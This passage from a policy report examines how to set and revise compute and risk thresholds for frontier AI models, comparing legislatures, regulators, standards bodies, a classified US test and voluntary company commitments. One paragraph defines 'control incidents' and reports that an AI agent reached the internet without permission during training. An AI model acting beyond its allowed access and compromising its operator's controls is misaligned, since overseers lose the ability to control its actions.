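Turning p into a compute threshold requires knowing how p depends on compute. Suppose a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has a 2.5 percent chance of producing a dangerous model, and this chance is proportional to compute. The threshold is then 10²⁶ FLOP for a loss of $1 billion and 10²⁴ FLOP for a loss of $100 billion. But if the chance only doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, the threshold for the larger loss falls to about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 can do in less than a day. The more weakly danger depends on compute, the more a given disagreement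 about losses changes the threshold.

The same rule can set a limit. If holding back a model would cost its users and developer $500 million and avert half of a $100 billion loss, the limit is a 1 percent chance of that loss. This is 40 times the trigger for a loss of the same size.

The rule assumes p is known, which it isn't for catastrophes. If p could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1 percent and the loss is $100 billion, the trigger of 0.025 percent falls inside that range, so the rule gives no clear answer. Assessing the model makes sense in such cases, partly because evaluators also learn something about later models. The formula leaves out that benefit, so the first model of a new kind is worth assessing at a lower p than the hundredth model of that kind.

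The rule also treats every loss as a sum of money. A country can rebuild after $100 billion of damage, but it can't revive the dead, and nobody can recall published weights. One could raise L to reflect this, but an infinite L would require an assessment of every model with any chance of being dangerous, so somebody still has to pick a finite number.

Finally, the rule does not account for the fact that the developer usually pays for the assessment while other people bear most of the loss. A company worth $1 billion can lose no more than that in a $100 billion disaster, so it would calculate its threshold as 2.5 percent instead of 0.025 percent, and could do so in good faith.

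### A cheap test before an expensive one

In the invented example from the start of this report, 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a compute threshold flags 50 models that include 9 of the 10. With a loss of $1 billion per dangerous model, assessment is worthwhile only if p, the probability that a model is dangerous, is above 2.5 percent. Assessing all 1,000 models isn't worthwhile, because p is only 1 percent. Among the 50 flagged models p is 18 percent, so assessing those is clearly worthwhile.

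One of the other 950 models is dangerous. Suppose an automated test costs $20,000 per model, catches a dangerous model 80 percent of the time and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. Testing all 950 costs $19 million and flags about 48 models, and fully assessing those 48 costs another $241 million. The table shows the expected loss averted minus the cost, compared with neither testing nor assessing the 950.

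| Loss from a dangerous model | Cheap test, then full assessment of flagged models | Full assessment of all 950 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | −$0.10 billion | −$4.55 billion |
| $10 billion | +$1.34 billion | −$2.75 billion |
| $100 billion | +$15.74 billion | +$15.25 billion |

At $10 billion, only the staged approach is worth the money. At $100 billion, both approaches are, but the staged one costs about an eighteenth as much.

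The same cheap test does harm if evaluators use it to exempt some of the 50 models above the compute threshold from full assessment. They would save about $200 million but miss, on average, 1.8 of the 9 dangerous models. Even at $1 billion per model, that costs $360 million. The test works better for selecting additional models for full assessment than for exempting models already above the threshold.

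*Scoping and Definitions Comments* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) recommends pairing compute with capability tests, as Heim and Koessler do. But to catch the small dangerous model in the example, someone would also have to test models below the compute threshold. The cheap test for those models costs $19 million, which a public agency could afford. The agency could run the test itself on models with published weights, but it would need the developer's help with closed models.

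### Five ways to settle the number

| Who decides | Case | Speed | Openness | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | California's SB 53 | A year from the request for expert advice to the signature | Public drafts, debates and votes | Companies lobby over numbers that will bind them |
| A regulator that can revise | European Commission and the 10²⁵ threshold | Three to six months for objections, after drafting | Published text | Governments want their own AI companies to succeed |
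| A standards body | CEN and CENELEC | Years | Committees draft, and users often have to buy the result | Many of the experts work for affected companies |
| A secret government test | Executive Order 14409 | 60 days | Almost none | The same official sets the standard and applies it |
| The developers | The Seoul commitments | Nine months | Published policies, mostly private test results | Companies grade their own models |

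California's process was slow but easy to follow. Governor Newsom asked for expert advice in September 2024. The experts published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and finished in June. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The 10²⁶ threshold itself got less attention than the long process suggests, since it had come from President Biden's executive order.

Standards bodies are slower still. In 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act, and they missed the April 2025 deadline. Those standards mostly concern high-risk uses such as hiring software, not the 10²⁵ threshold. For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice serves as a substitute until a standard exists. The Code was planned for May 2025, according to Raman and colleagues, but came out in July, and it left each developer to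 decide what level of risk is acceptable.

This division of labour is partly sensible. Engineers on a committee are well placed to decide how to count FLOP or run a hacking test, but they have no special authority to decide how many deaths are tolerable, which is a question for elected officials. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that setting risk thresholds involves difficult value judgements and calls for a multilateral discussion.

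### The secret test

The classified American benchmark came with a framework for using it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House met its August 1 deadline for the framework but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

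Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Congress could ask for both, and neither would require revealing test questions.

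The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch errors. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't take developers' money. These assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government, because their centres take money from the Pentagon, which the agency is part of.

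A secret threshold makes it hard for a company to show that officials have treated it unfairly, or for officials to show that they haven't. This matters because the government has disputes with developers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that Anthropic was suing to overturn the label when the order came out.

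The only public number in the process is the 30 days of government access. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The 30-day period looks more like a compromise than an estimate of how long a careful review takes.

### What became of the Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to set and publish thresholds for intolerable risk. Raman and colleagues report that 27 countries and the European Union also said they would define such thresholds before the next summit, in Paris. Governments did not agree on any at the Paris summit in February 2025, so the companies' own thresholds became the standard by default.

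The companies did better than the governments. Most frontier developers now have a published policy, though METR lists only twelve, so at least four of the original signatories are missing. Under the commitments, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But the company usually makes that assessment itself, and Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause shows how easily a company can change a voluntary limit.

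Letting companies alone decide whether a rule covers them has failed before. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that this can lead to widespread "null compliance". When few companies report anything, an outsider can't tell whether the others are breaking the rule or have decided that it doesn't apply to them.

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious place for developers to agree on common levels. Its February 2025 brief compares the types of threshold but sets no level, and lists as an open question how to determine whether a model has crossed one. The forum has the expertise and can move faster than a legislature. However, its members would be choosing the rules for their own products, and a lax common threshold could be worse than several different ones if it gave every member an excuse to do no more than it required.

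The national AI institutes have mostly supplied tests and advice rather than thresholds. The American institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence because an executive order changed the government's term for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In October 2026 it published ten voluntary practices with two security agencies. One practice is to assess risks before every training run, evaluation or deployment, and to start only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The company again decides how much risk is acceptable.

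The practices do contain useful shared definitions. A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. Companies can investigate such events without first agreeing on an amount of compute or a test score. An agent that reaches the internet without permission during training, as OpenAI's did in May, would probably count even if it harmed nobody, though California's definition of a safety incident might not cover it.

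The White House accord, a voluntary agreement with six companies, follows the same pattern. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the deadlines set in December 2026: the companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. These deadlines are for setting up oversight, and none specifies how dangerous a model must be before the auditor should object.

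### Changing the number later

Because any fixed threshold goes out of date, Arnold and Bernardo call a way to update it perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They expect legislators to leave this out unless somebody insists. The final version of SB 1047, which was vetoed, allowed adjustments only for inflation.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act when that is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission makes such a change itself, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend to six. The Commission can also revise the criteria in Annex XIII this way. It has so far left the threshold at 10²⁵.

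California's yearly review is weaker, because the Department of Technology only recommends changes and the legislature has to enact them. If legislators acted on the first review in 2027, the new definition would normally apply from January 2028.

Such delays matter more when training efficiency improves quickly. The table shows how far a compute threshold has drifted, just before each revision, from the level of ability it was meant to capture.

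| Time between revisions | If the compute needed falls threefold a year | If it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times too high | 2.4 times |
| 1 year | 3 times | 6 times |
| 3 years | 27 times | 216 times |

Frequent changes to a threshold make planning harder for developers, who prepare large runs many months ahead and need to know which rules will apply. Arnold and Bernardo also warn that an agency could extend its power far beyond what legislators intended, or lack the staff to revise the threshold well. They recommend reviews on a fixed timetable, advance notice with a chance to comment, a competent agency with enough resources, and a purpose clause that restricts what future updates may cover.

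If a purpose clause let updates to the threshold cover only the most advanced models, a regulator could never extend it to cheaper models that later gained a dangerous ability. The example clause that Arnold and Bernardo give avoids this by also letting updates cover models that substantially increase a named risk.

They also suggest exempting a model from some duties if it has contributed nothing to a particular risk after months of use. That works for common harms such as fraud but badly for rare catastrophes, since a model with a 1 percent chance per year of causing one has about a 99.5 percent chance of getting through its first six months without incident.

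A schedule announced in advance could let the threshold change regularly and predictably. For example, a law could set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP in 2027 and divide it by three each year unless the regulator finds a reason to do otherwise, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2028 and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2029. If efficiency actually improved sixfold a year, the threshold would be 4 times too high after two years, while a fixed one would be 36 times too high. However, the number of covered models would grow each year even if evaluators had found nothing dangerous in them, so the regulator would need to be willing to stop the schedule.

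Industry will usually press for a higher threshold, and American banking shows what can go wrong. The California report mentions that banks with $250 billion or more in assets count as systemically important. Congress raised that threshold from $50 billion in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it failed in March 2023, and the government treated its collapse as a threat to the whole financial system. Stricter supervision might not have saved the bank, but the bank was plainly important to the system despite being below the new threshold.

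Sometimes the measure has to change. The California report recommends that policymakers be able to replace a metric as well as adjust its value, and that they start from the purpose of the rule. For example, revenue suits a rule meant to protect start-ups, while test results suit one meant to prevent misuse. A measure expressed as a share also goes out of date more slowly. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish how they divide their compute and let an outside auditor check it. If work that makes models more capable were capped at 20 percent of compute, the same share would apply whatever chips the company used. But Dean and Larsen concede that such work is hard to define, and a company near the cap would have an incentive to label its research as something else.

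A trigger can change more often than a limit. A developer that unexpectedly falls above a new trigger has to pay for an assessment ($5 million in the example), while one that unexpectedly falls above a new limit may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model it can't release. An agency could revise triggers every six months on short notice. Limits could change once a year and apply only to runs that start after the announcement, with an emergency exception for dangers that evaluators have demonstrated.
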